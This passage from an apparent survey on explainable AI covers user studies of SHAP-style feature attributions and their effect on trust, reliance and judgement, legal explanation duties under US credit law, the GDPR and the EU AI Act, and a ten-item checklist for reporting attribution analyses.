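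"Comprehension" here meant reading off the decision, the most important feature and the direction of each feature's influence. These questions suit attributions, which partly explains the low score of the plots in the fifth row. Those plots show what would happen if a feature changed, which is often what an applicant wants to know.

Participants who understood more trusted the model slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), and their perception of bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. In follow-up experiments that tested cause and effect, adding explicit numbers to the plots in the fifth row raised comprehension and lowered trust, while replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust. A good explanation should lower trust in a biased model and raise it in a fairer one.

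In a third experiment, Kaufman and colleagues used the same biased model and compared a simplified display with one that had extra plots. People who saw the extra plots noticed less bias and trusted the model more, though their comprehension was almost the same. The effects were small, but a company could use them to make an unfair model look better without misstating any attributions.

Medical studies more often measure whether doctors follow an AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. An AI suggestion changed their prescriptions, but adding feature importances did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with how much the explanations influenced them, so satisfaction surveys may be a poor measure of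 that influence.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found, by contrast, that doctors accepted advice more readily when it came with SHAP values and a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values only or no explanation. Senior doctors' final answers moved 34% of the way towards the advice when they saw only the result, 57% when they also saw SHAP values, and 73% when they saw both SHAP values and a clinical explanation.

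Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who used explanation interfaces relied too much on the AI system, partly because of better understanding and higher trust. In the fraud and credit audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary-care doctors and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

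An explanation can raise reviewers' accuracy without improving their judgement. Suppose reviewers see 100 predictions, 80 of them right, and accept 70% of both the right and the wrong ones. They choose correctly 62 times, accepting 56 right predictions and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If an explanation makes them accept 90% of both kinds, they choose correctly 74 times (72 + 2). Their accuracy has risen by 12 points, but they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and they now accept 18 wrong predictions instead of 14. A study has to report the two acceptance rates separately to show whether an explanation improves judgement.

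There is fairly good evidence that attributions help people understand a model when the task is small or the fault is one an outsider can recognise, such as a model's reliance on snow or message headers. The evidence that attributions lead people to trust the right predictions is much weaker, so an organisation that uses them should test its own readers on cases where the model is known to be wrong. Usage figures can't replace this test. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, but the study didn't measure whether they read them correctly.

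Offering more than one kind of explanation may also help. Most of the heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a first overview but wanted "what if" explanations for predictions that seemed uncertain.

### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell rejected applicants either the reasons for the rejection or that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so telling applicants that they didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

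An attribution can therefore help a lender comply if the lender chooses the value function carefully. Conditional SHAP values, unlike marginal ones, might lead the lender to name a factor that the system never scored. The lender must also turn the numbers into reasons an applicant can understand, such as "income insufficient for the amount of credit requested" instead of "Income: −0.4".

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither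 a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An attribution doesn't show this, so the company would have to run the model again, for example with half the customer's debt. A list of SHAP values might still be part of an adequate answer, together with a plain description of the data used and the comparison group.

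Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has the right to a clear explanation from the organisation using the system, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

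Attributions could help identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't show the system's role in it. To explain that role, a bank would have to say, for instance, whether a loan officer saw the score before deciding and how often officers overrule it.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the starting date is now less clear. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Lawyers could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system. A cautious lender can prepare its explanations now, since the GDPR already requires much of the same information for automated decisions.

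### A reporting checklist

A reader can't interpret an attribution without knowing how the analyst computed it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes ten items for every study to report, though they are not an agreed standard. The last column condenses the survey's example, a credit risk model.

| Item | What to report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model and the output to be explained | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
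| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | The 14 columns of the table |
| 3 | Reference data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4 | Value function | Marginal |
| 5 | Path or method of handling coalitions | TreeSHAP |
| 6 | Axioms that hold and axioms that don't | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity all hold |
| 7 | Size of the approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact, with no sampling error |
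| 8 | Result of a randomisation check | Little similarity to attributions from a randomised model (below 0.1) |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example fits into a short paragraph, so lack of space is no reason to omit these details. An analyst can still fill in every line and leave gaps, as the example does. It lacks the measure of stability listed in item 9. Its entry for item 7 is also doubtful, because the SHAP package's tree explainer only approximates attributions for probabilities. Even an exact calculation is exact only for the reference rows used, which may be just 100 of the 1,000.

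A better entry for item 7 would give the number of rows the software actually used and the largest change in any attribution over several fresh draws of rows. Item 1 would give the units of the attributions (log-odds or probabilities), and readers could tell from the software version which defaults applied.

An eleventh item could cover who will read the attributions and what they will decide, which the other ten omit. For a rejected applicant, it would name the comparison group in plain words and list each change the lender tested by rerunning the model, with the result.
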